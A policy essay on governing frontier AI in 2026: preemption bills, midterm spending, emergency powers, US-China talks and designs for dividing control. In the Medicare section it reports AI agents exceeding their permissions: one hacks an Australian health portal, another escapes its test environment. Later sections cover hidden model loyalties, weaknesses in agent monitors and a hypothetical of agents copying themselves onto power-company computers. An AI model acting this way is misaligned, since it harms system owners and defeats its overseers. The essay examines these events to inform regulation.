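The state penalties are small for companies of this size. A developer with revenue of $50 billion a year earns $1 million in about ten minutes. The daily penalty in the federal draft would be much harder to ignore, because a single violation lasting a year could cost $365 million.

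Whistleblower rules help meet the first of the four conditions, that someone learns of the abuse. An engineer at a company can tell whether it follows its published safety framework, which a regulator can't learn from reading the document. SB 53's ban on retaliation mainly protects employees whose job is to assess or manage serious risks, so a salesperson who noticed a dangerous shortcut would have less protection.

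Audits would make regulators less dependent on employees willing to risk their careers. The June draft would give auditors full access to a developer's records, staff and systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). California legislators have also considered who should do such checks. SB 813 began in 2025 as a plan for the state to recognise private bodies that certify AI models, and AB 1405 began the same year as a plan to make AI auditors enrol with the state.

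### The FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act

The June draft would have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models, while leaving them free to regulate how people use AI. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes Brad Carson, a former congressman who campaigns for AI regulation, calling preemption a "generational mistake". Fiefia and 202 other state lawmakers signed a letter against it, warning that the industry would use the preemption clause to challenge other state laws in court.

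On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the draft's safety rules as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). Developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations would have to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and undergo review by independent verification organisations. Section 9(b) would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. States could still regulate companies that deploy AI, protect minors and set conditions for their own purchases.

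Trahan changed her approach to preemption on 19 November. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that her new summary of the bill changes Section 9(b) to "floor preemption", under which state laws remain in force if they protect people more than the federal law does. For example, if the federal law required incident reports within 15 days, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline, but the federal deadline would override another state's 30-day deadline.

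In other cases, it will be harder to judge which law is "more protective". A state might demand faster reports than the federal law but accept less detail in them. Comparing each duty separately would usually be easier than deciding which law is better as a whole, but companies and states would probably still argue over it in court. Trahan has not released the full text. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him, according to a Politico report summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her new version would also require disclosure and audits when developers use AI systems to help build new models with little human involvement.

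Also on 19 November, Democratic Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Representative Celeste Maloy outlined the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. According to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the act would require safety frameworks, incident reports and more transparency, with civil penalties for violations. Jacobs calls it "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states.

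The proposal goes further than SB 53 or the RAISE Act by giving the government emergency authority to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger. After the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, companies have reason to ask who would hold that authority and how soon a judge would review its use. The sponsors promise due process but are still drafting the bill.

### One national standard or many state laws

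Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, says state laws can place conflicting demands on companies. Some online safety laws require a website to verify users' ages, while others restrict the personal data needed to do so. States may also define AI products differently. At the panel Keith reported on, Schruers said that small businesses bear the heaviest costs and that some services may leave states where compliance is difficult.

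CCIA's chief economist estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption. The estimate depends on the trade group's own assumptions and covers state AI laws in general, so it is little evidence about frontier safety laws, whose main duties fall only on companies earning over $500 million. The burden on small firms is a much better argument against a patchwork of rules for every business that uses AI than against frontier safety laws.

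A democratic argument for a national standard seems stronger than the economic one. If developers everywhere follow California's rules, California's legislators in effect govern people in Ohio, who can't vote them out. Severe AI risks also cross state lines, and Fiefia accepts that the federal government should deal with them.

But Congress could have set a national standard at any time and has not. Fiefia calls the states "laboratories of democracy", where legislators can try different rules and Congress can copy the ones that work. He objects to a three-year freeze on state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI" and new risks could appear while the states were unable to respond. The experiments have produced few results so far, since SB 53 has applied for less than a year and New York's law has not yet taken effect.

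A federal floor would let states keep experimenting and protect people in states without AI laws. Companies would still face different rules, but they could often comply by following the strictest rules everywhere. A ceiling would be easier to justify if the federal law were at least as strict as the best state laws. Butler proposes something similar, with Congress matching the strongest state protections and courts resolving any direct conflicts. At the panel on 1 December, neither he nor Fiefia expected a comprehensive federal law within a year, and Schruers doubted that any law would be comprehensive.

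### The November 2026 midterms

Lau and colleagues count at least 259 Democrats to 173 Republicans in the next House, and a Democratic majority of 56 to 44 in the Senate. Democrats also took six governorships from Republicans, for a total of 30, and won full control of six more state governments. Voters were able to take Congress away from the president's party in November, which is the most basic test of vertical accountability.

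It is much less clear whether they were voting about AI. Lau and colleagues write that voters "appear to have handed lawmakers a mandate to address AI policy", citing an NBC exit poll. Nazzaro and Frazin report that 23% of voters in that poll called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor. In the same poll, 76% said they would oppose a new data centre in their community. Voters also backed restrictions on data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, or 39 by another count.

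These results show broad opposition to building data centres. In a survey of 1,000 adults in August, 65% opposed data centres in their communities. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports that, when asked why, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life, 10% utility bills and 13% distrust of AI or the industry. Some of these people may want audits of frontier models, but a deadline for incident reports would not help someone worried about her water supply. Legislators could address her concern by restricting construction without regulating AI models.

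In an NBC poll in October, only 3% named data centres as the most important issue facing the country. This is consistent with the exit poll, since a voter can have several major concerns but only one main one. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters but not the most important issue. The economy and the president mattered more, and CBS News (2026) called the election "clearly a referendum on Mr. Trump".

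In the August survey, opponents of data centres were more likely to support Democrats, even after allowing for party and ideology. But people who had already chosen a Democrat may have adopted the candidate's view of data centres. Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). Reason suggests that Republicans had also turned against data centres, so the issue no longer set Democrats apart. Democrats in difficult seats might also have been more likely to run such advertising.

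The exit poll is therefore evidence that candidates had reason to pay attention to data centres, but not that voters endorsed floor preemption or six-monthly audits. The Annenberg survey that Hendrix cites is better evidence of support for regulating AI, although it didn't measure how many people would change their vote over the issue.

With 56 Senate seats, the new Democratic majority needs at least four Republicans to end debate on most bills, and Trump could still veto the result. Hakeem Jeffries, who is likely to become speaker, has not ruled out a special House panel on AI, but some incoming chairs have lobbied against one to protect their committees' authority.

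### What AI money bought

Two political networks with AI industry backing, Leading the Future and Public First, spent heavily on the midterms through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but can't give money directly to federal candidates. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes Leading the Future as favouring light regulation and a national rulebook that overrides state laws. Public First wants stronger safeguards.

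| | Leading the Future | Public First |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prominent backers | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei |
| Midterm spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Congressional candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

The spending figures and election results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Leading the Future backed many candidates who were almost certain to win, so its higher success rate doesn't show that its money was more effective. Shortly before the election, Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

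The largest fight between Leading the Future and Public First was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. The contest mobilised supporters of regulation. Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million after OpenAI employees protested.

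Groups linked to Leading the Future then spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, nicknamed her "Data Center Darline" and won. Elon Musk spent roughly $224 million to help Republicans in Texas, but Democrats won nearly every statewide race there, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026).

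Campaign spending did not reliably lead politicians to agree with donors. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the incoming governor of Florida, who later supported state AI laws that its donors oppose. Public First helped elect Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado to the House, both of whom had written major state AI laws.

Election results can't show every effect of this spending. A state legislator who saw a super PAC spend $8 million against Bores might decide never to sponsor an AI bill, and that decision would leave no record. Donations to safe candidates can also secure access to them later. That access is particularly useful to opponents of regulation, because they need to stop a bill at only one of the five stages, while its supporters have to get it through all of them.

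### Companies and the laws that bind them

AI companies finance both networks, so even the one that favours regulation depends partly on money from a company that would be regulated. Anthropic has also given members of Congress its own draft bill. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the bill would require large developers to test their models, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers, report major incidents and submit to regular outside reviews. It would also override some state laws on these subjects.

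The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from biological weapons, cyberattacks or models that escape from their developers. Only the Commerce Department could intervene, and it would first have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. Requiring a judge's approval would protect companies from the kind of retaliation that Judge Lin found in Anthropic's case, but it could delay action against a dangerous model. Anthropic has an obvious interest in both the high threshold and the court hearing.

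A self-interested company can still propose a good law. Developers know how their models fail, and legislators who refused their advice would write worse laws. Anthropic's bill would also impose real duties on Anthropic. Company influence is most dangerous when only the companies have technical knowledge, because legislators then can't tell whether an objection is practical or merely self-serving. Congress could rely less on companies by hiring its own experts and publishing the drafts that companies submit.

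Companies can keep influencing the rules after a law passes. The California and New York laws leave much of the content of a safety framework to the developer, so a company can limit its obligations under the framework by promising little. Audits have a similar weakness if nobody first defines what auditors should measure, a problem that Schruers raised in Washington. He suggested using standards from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization, but companies often help write those standards.

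Fiefia also raised the problem that a developer that chooses and pays its own auditor can replace one who is too strict. American financial regulators faced the same problem in 2001, when the energy company Enron collapsed after its auditor had approved misleading accounts. Congress responded by creating a board to inspect the auditors of public companies and by taking the choice of auditor away from company managers. For AI, a regulator could assign auditors from an approved list and bill the developer, so that auditors wouldn't lose a client for reporting a serious failure.

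## Speed, emergencies and rivalry between states

Legislators who pass a frontier safety law in 2027 will have drafted much of it with 2026 models in mind. Some people conclude from such delays that constitutional limits are too slow for AI. Their argument has four premises.

1. AI capabilities change within months.
2. Laws take years to draft, pass and enforce.
3. AI can do irreversible harm in the meantime.
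4. A state that stops to deliberate loses to a rival that doesn't.

The first three premises could equally justify slowing AI down until the law catches up. The fourth turns them into an argument for fewer limits, because it implies that slowing down is itself dangerous.

### Fast models and slow statutes

The research organisation METR measures the length of tasks that AI models can complete with a 50% success rate, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found that this length had doubled about every three months since 2024. Later estimates by the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic are closer to four months. If the length doubled every four months, it would grow 64-fold while a legislature spent two years on a bill. METR says its current tests can't reliably measure tasks of more than about 16 hours, and a model that can do longer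 tasks isn't necessarily more dangerous, but the first premise still looks sound.

The second premise is true of new statutes. The EU's rules for high-risk AI, for example, will start to apply more than six years after the Commission proposed them. But officials and judges can apply existing laws to new technology immediately. Judge Lin blocked most of the government's measures against Anthropic 17 days after the company sued. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used a 2018 law to restrict an AI model in the week of its release.

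### The Medicare breach

In 2026, several developers' AI agents got into outside computer systems without permission, mostly during training or testing. The intrusion into Hugging Face in July was one case. Just Security notes that less than two weeks after that intrusion became known, Anthropic reported that one of its experimental models had escaped its test environment and hacked into external systems.

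A breach in Australia has the most detailed public record. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute, then hacked into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

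| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 18 June 2026 | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 11 August | OpenAI finds the breach while reviewing old training and test runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails the agency that runs the portal | 84 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 93 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes it public | 98 |
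| 6 October | A parliamentary hearing, at which OpenAI apologises | 110 |
| 10 November | The government announces plans for an AI safety regulator | 145 |
| 2027 | The government plans to introduce a bill | at least 197 |

TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* gives the figure as 84 days. Counting strictly by Australian dates gives 83, because it was already 19 June there when the agent got in.

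Nobody at OpenAI noticed the breach for the first 54 days, so a duty to report it would have achieved nothing in that time. For the next 30 days, OpenAI knew about the breach but did not tell the government. A 72-hour deadline like New York's, counted from OpenAI's discovery, would have brought the report forward from day 84 to day 57. Earlier warning would have required OpenAI to monitor its agents as they worked, or the government to detect the intruder itself. When OpenAI did report the breach, it emailed an inbox for tip-offs from the public, and government staff first looked at the email almost 36 hours later.

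Albanese was right to call the delay unacceptable, but OpenAI apparently hadn't broken any reporting rule. CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament they could choose whether to notify the authorities, and that they would welcome a legal duty to do so.

In September Albanese said an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges, according to KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026). By November the federal police had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened a criminal investigation. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the government has instead accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. The government plans compulsory incident reports, independent tests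 of models and a regulator that can impose significant penalties. It will also consider making it a crime for developers not to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from doing harm.

A parliamentary committee has since made 46 recommendations of its own. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) says one of them would stop regulators from using a company's compulsory incident report to penalise it, although they could still investigate independently. This should make companies more candid, but some might report early to make a penalty harder to impose. None of these proposals is law yet, so almost six months after the breach, OpenAI had received complaints but no known penalty.

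The breach provides little evidence about irreversible harm, because the portal held aggregate figures rather than patients' records, and the government described the files as "not particularly sensitive". An agent that altered hospital prescriptions could have killed someone on the first day, and no report or hearing would have undone the death.

### Who can order a halt?

No American statute gives a federal agency general authority to stop a company from deploying a dangerous AI model, but in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to achieve much the same result.

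On 12 June the US government told Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic couldn't separate users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

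The Commerce Department worried that users could get around the safeguards that stopped Fable 5 from finding security flaws in software. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* explains that the department relied on a power to control emerging technologies and on a rule about foreign military intelligence. Treating access to a model as an export was new. Two weeks later, the department exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and some trusted partners from the controls on Mythos 5, but not from those on Fable 5.

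Anthropic said the government had given it only "verbal evidence" of a narrow weakness, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*. Two days before the order, the company had called for the government to have the power to block models with unacceptable risks. These positions are consistent, since a company can want officials to have a power and still object to how they use it.

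American law has long allowed officials to act before holding a hearing in an emergency. In 1908 the Supreme Court held that Chicago could seize and destroy rotten poultry this way because the owner could sue afterwards. A fast order against an AI model can meet the same standard, but a later hearing is of little use to a company that has never seen the evidence in writing.

The EU has clearer rules. Under the AI Act, the Commission can require the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict it, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Commission normally has to hear from the developer first, unless the matter is too urgent. National authorities have similar powers over high-risk systems.

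These powers might not have stopped the agent in Australia. OpenAI had not put that model on the market, so there was nothing to withdraw. The American order did apply inside Anthropic, but only to staff who were foreign nationals.

Lau and colleagues report that the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the U.S. government to be able to halt the deployment of models that pose catastrophic risks. The proposed SAFE AI Act would create a similar emergency power.

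### When companies pause by themselves

Companies have also stopped work without being ordered to. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. In September, it paused training of its most capable models after its agents probed American government websites, the Associated Press reported. OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident in its additional safeguards.

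These pauses delayed OpenAI's work and may have prevented further incidents. But OpenAI decided which work to stop and when its safeguards were good enough to restart. Outsiders who thought it had resumed too early could complain but couldn't make it stop again, whereas a company that ignores a lawful order to pause risks penalties.

Some decisions are neither ordered by the government nor entirely voluntary. On the day of the second letter to Anthropic, another developer limited its new models to a small group of partners at the government's request. Mondaq reports that the company called this a "short-term step". Nobody had ordered the limit, but the company had just seen what the Commerce Department could do to a competitor.

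### Emergency powers and how they end

Emergency powers let a government do things that the law normally forbids or leaves to the legislature, such as detaining people without charge. Constitutions try to keep these powers temporary through deadlines, legislative votes and court review. The South Korean Assembly used such a rule when it voted to end martial law.

Powers granted in an emergency often last longer than the danger. In *When the Guardrails Come Off*, Ryan (2026) draws on three decades of work in fragile and post-conflict countries to warn that "emergency powers outlast emergencies".

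American law makes it easy for a president to claim emergency powers and keep them. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a president can declare an emergency alone and gain access to special powers in more than a hundred other statutes. The declaration lapses after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents renewed Jimmy Carter's 1979 declaration over Iran for more than four decades. Congress can vote to end an emergency, but the president can veto that vote, as Trump did in 2019 over his border wall. Overriding the veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so a president can keep the powers with the support of 34 senators.

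Some emergency powers could apply to AI. The Communications Act of 1934 lets a president who proclaims a state or threat of war close facilities for wire communication. Lawyers disagree about whether this power covers the internet, and nobody has tested it on a data centre.

### Ackerman's rising majorities

The law professor Bruce Ackerman proposed a stricter system in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), a response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. The president could act alone for a week or two. The powers would then lapse unless both chambers of Congress voted to continue them. Each renewal would last two months and require a larger majority than the one before.

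Suppose that in February 2027 AI agents copy themselves onto several electricity companies' computers. The president declares an emergency, shuts down data centres and lets officials search private servers without warrants. The next Senate will have 44 Republicans, so the president would need the following support if every member voted.

| Day | Majority needed to continue | House votes | Senate votes | Senate Democrats needed if all Republicans agree |
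| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 14 | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 14 | More than 50% | 218 | 51 | 7 |
| about 74 | 60% | 261 | 60 | 16 |
| about 134 | 70% | 305 | 70 | 26 |
| about 194, then every two months | 80% | 348 | 80 | 36 |

Forty-one senators could end the emergency if the companies had removed the agents by day 74, and only 21 would be needed by day 194. Legislators also need to know whether the danger has passed, so Ackerman wanted opposition members to hold a majority on the committees that oversee the emergency.

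The plan works best once people are less afraid. In September 2001 Congress authorised military force with only one vote against it across both chambers, enough to satisfy even the 80% rule. The plan also does more to limit how long a president holds the powers than how he first uses them. In two weeks, software could copy and analyse every message on the searched servers, and the government would still have the results after the powers lapsed. Courts would have to stay open during those two weeks, with authority to stop illegal searches and order officials to delete the data.

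A long-lasting danger causes the opposite difficulty. If the agents' code had spread around the world, the threat might last for years, and a minority could end useful measures before it was over. Ackerman's answer would be for Congress to use the six months or so provided by the first three votes to pass a permanent law on infected computers, by the usual majorities and within the usual constitutional limits.

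### Does the state that deliberates lose?

Trump has repeatedly rejected calls to slow AI development, saying that a slowdown could help China get ahead. "I don't mind guardrails," he told CBS News in November, but he didn't want to put the United States in "a deep second position". He added that China has no guardrails, but Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026) points out that Beijing has complex rules on AI use, and that some Chinese companies are deliberately reducing their models' hacking abilities. Those rules restrain Chinese companies, though they may not restrain the country's leadership.

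There is a case for fewer limits even if China has rules of its own. If AI speeds up AI research, a small lead could quickly become a large one. In a battle, a weapon that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't. And a country can't be sure what its rival is building in secret, so it may be safer to assume the worst.

How much a limit on AI weakens a country against its rivals depends on what it limits. Suppose that American developers are six months ahead and that each new model waits 30 days for tests before release. Their lead in released models falls to five months, but it doesn't keep falling with each new model, because developers can train the next one during the tests. A two-year halt to all training would eliminate the lead if China continued. A ban on using AI to monitor peaceful American protesters wouldn't reduce the lead, whether or not China did the same, because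 such monitoring does nothing to help the United States compete.

Dario Amodei drew a similar distinction in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), arguing that democracies should stay ahead of autocracies and use AI to defend themselves, but reject uses that would make them resemble their opponents. He was especially worried about mass surveillance and propaganda aimed at a democracy's own citizens. Ryan quotes his warning that a government could produce "a complete list of anyone who disagrees" with it, including people who had never said so.

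In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for outside evaluators within AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. These proposals are compatible with wanting a national lead, because a country that is ahead can give up some of its lead to work on safety. Amodei's company would also gain if the United States held back Chinese competitors.

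Limits on a government can also help it in a long rivalry. After the Glorious Revolution gave Parliament control over taxes, lenders trusted England's government more. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, and the borrowing helped pay for a war against the richer and less constrained French monarchy. In *The Democratic Advantage* (2003), Kenneth Schultz and Barry Weingast argue that limited governments can outlast their rivals because lenders believe their promises to repay. A contest over AI might be too short for cheaper borrowing to matter, so this history is better evidence against the general claim that limits are a handicap than a basis for predictions about AI.

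The same logic could apply to agreements on AI. An independent press, a court or an opposition committee may expose a government that secretly breaks a promise, which gives its rival more reason to believe the promise. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted by Khaleej Times, says Chinese AI companies are "scared of revealing things that might hurt their reputation". But elections can undo promises. After a change of president, the United States left the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, which the Senate had never approved as a treaty.

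### Talks between the United States and China

Washington and Beijing planned to begin formal AI talks after a summit in May 2026. Disagreements over scope and timing delayed the talks, and officials then held the first AI discussion as part of trade negotiations in New York, according to 최 in *미중, 선전 APEC계기 AI 협력 틀 구축 논의, 기술패권 경쟁 속 실무협의*.

In September Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed on a regular dialogue about AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists has suggested that such a channel could matter if American AI agents broke into Chinese infrastructure by accident, because Washington would need to convince Beijing that it wasn't a deliberate attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor who asks whether the agreement defines an "incident" and who would answer at each end. The Medicare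 breach raises a further difficulty, because a government can't use the channel to explain an incident that its own companies haven't reported to it.

On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two sides would also exchange methods for testing models before release. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that he did not say whether the incident channel was working.

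Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions and AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. China's state news agency described Xi's position more generally, as keeping AI "under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). In 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden had already agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. If the new understanding covers other major weapons, it goes further than the 2024 agreement and partly addresses the fear that a cautious army would lose to an automated one. But each side would need a way to check that the other was complying.

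Chan thinks an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Less formal cooperation is still possible. Just Security compares AI with research on dangerous germs, where many countries follow World Health Organization standards for secure laboratories without a binding treaty on the subject.

The current understandings depend heavily on two people. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that Trump assured Xi the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Trump's term ends in January 2029. To bind his successor more firmly, he would need an act of Congress or a treaty approved by two-thirds of the Senate, and Congress could then demand to know how the government would verify China's compliance.

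## Designs for dividing control over powerful AI

Control of the most capable AI in the United States and China could come to depend on only a few people in each country, just as the understandings between the two countries depend on Trump and Xi. The head of a frontier developer or government project can decide who uses a new model, for what purpose, and whether anyone else finds out. Designs for dividing control need to prevent any one person or body from secretly directing such a system, while still letting hospitals, tax offices and armies use it for lawful work.

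Forethought accepts that a determined leader could dismantle many safeguards on the way to seizing power. It still expects safeguards to help, because some leaders would attempt a coup only if an easy opportunity arose, and because other powerful people would resist losing safeguards that protect them.

### Approval by several people

Engineers can split a cryptographic key among five people so that any three can unlock a system. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet addresses, similarly requires at least three of seven keyholders to use the internet's master signing key. Forethought suggests requiring several people's permission before anyone opens a model that lacks safeguards. An order to military AI could also need approval from several senior officials, and perhaps a judge could veto it.

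The number of approvals required makes a large difference. In a hypothetical example, five keyholders decide independently, and each approves 20% of abusive requests and refuses 10% of legitimate ones.

| Approvals needed | Abusive requests that pass | Legitimate requests that pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One keyholder deciding alone | 20% | 90% |
| Three of five | 5.8% | 99.1% |
| Four of five | 0.7% | 91.9% |
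| All five | 0.03% | 59% |

Requiring approval from three of five keyholders lets through fewer illegitimate requests than relying on a single keyholder, and it also blocks fewer legitimate ones. Requiring all five to approve blocks about four legitimate requests in ten. But if one chief executive can dismiss all five keyholders, their decisions aren't independent, and she may get every approval she asks for. The rule also has to cover the decision itself, not just the steps that carry it out. Two American officers must act together to launch a nuclear missile, but the president can order the launch alone.

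### Several independent suppliers

Forethought recommends that armed forces develop their AI with systems from several independent companies. If one company secretly planted a loyalty, that loyalty would affect only part of the force, and the other companies' systems could monitor for it. The American space shuttle had a similar safeguard against programming errors. Four of its five main computers ran the same software, and the fifth ran a backup written by a different company, so one error couldn't disable all five.

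This protection disappears if all the suppliers used the same company's AI to build their systems, so buyers need to know how each one was made. Using several suppliers also costs more, and one supplier's model may be noticeably worse than the others.

### Rules inside the developer

Companies use their strongest models internally before releasing them, sometimes in versions that haven't been trained to refuse harmful requests. Forethought proposes that developers log every use of these versions, have several people review the code that shapes a model, and give different teams control of different stages of training. A company can also record a digital fingerprint of a finished model and later check that nobody has altered it. Senior executives are the hardest to guard against because they can demand exceptions.

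Governments know little about this internal use, though California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

Auditors can also test a model for hidden loyalties. In a 2025 experiment, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, then asked teams of auditors to work out what it was. Auditors who could search the training data found it, but a team that could only question the model did not. An executive who planted a real loyalty would try to hide the evidence, so auditors would probably also need the training code and records of who changed it.

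Anthropic and OpenAI already publish behaviour rules for their general-purpose models, so users can report violations. Forethought wants developers to share the full rules for military and AI-research models with several trusted bodies, and to publish redacted versions. If a developer has an internal model that follows different rules, the published rules reveal little about it unless someone outside management can examine the model.

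### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside testers have often worked on terms that the developer set. METR (2026) disclosed that its June report on the GPT-5.6 Sol model needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute couldn't verify the final version of another OpenAI model's safeguards against misuse for hacking.

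Embedded evaluators work inside the company they assess. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR researchers office space, company laptops and roughly the same access as its own risk-assessment staff. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture remain off limits. Anthropic can require METR to redact a few predefined kinds of information, but it can't veto a report, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. METR had already criticised the company in May, when it found that Anthropic's assessment of the risks from automated AI research did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026).

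Anthropic compares the arrangement with bank supervision, in which examiners work permanently inside the largest banks. But bank examiners have legal powers, and their agency can order a bank to change its practices, whereas METR can only investigate and publish. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, who doubts that six people can audit a frontier developer.

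OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September to follow Anthropic in expanding evaluators' access, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce will examine the quality of OpenAI's own tests, and Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training.

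In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes these projects but argues that they fall well short of Altman's promise. The evaluators have no access to the company's Slack, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

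A dispute over contact with outsiders had already damaged trust. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom had helped investigate the Hugging Face intrusion. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said OpenAI's only stated reason for dismissing him was how he had communicated with METR, and that "talking to METR was my job" (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). OpenAI says the three broke its rules on sensitive information and, according to KJZZ, denies punishing them for raising concerns. Whoever is right, evaluators will learn less from staff who fear being fired for talking to them.

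Financial ties can also compromise evaluators. Anthropic pays its first embedded evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, and the two companies run a joint business group, according to the Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. METR states on its *Featured Research* page that it accepts no payment for this work, although companies give it access to their models.

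METR reports that one of its employees and a colleague from Redwood Research found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents in only three weeks of testing. But companies can withdraw voluntary access, so a statutory right would be more reliable. Dario Amodei called in June for compulsory testing by qualified outsiders, according to The Decoder.

### Boards, charters and trusts

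If an evaluator finds that a chief executive is misusing a model, the company's board has the authority to stop her, but that may not be enough. Staff can restrain a leader by refusing to cooperate, but they can also use that power to protect her from the board. In November 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with the board. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he returned within five days.

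In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26% of the shares and the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. The attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to oppose the change on certain conditions. Directors may consider only the company's mission when they decide safety and security questions, and a committee of the Foundation can halt a model's release. But when the new structure began, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so most of them were overseeing their own decisions.

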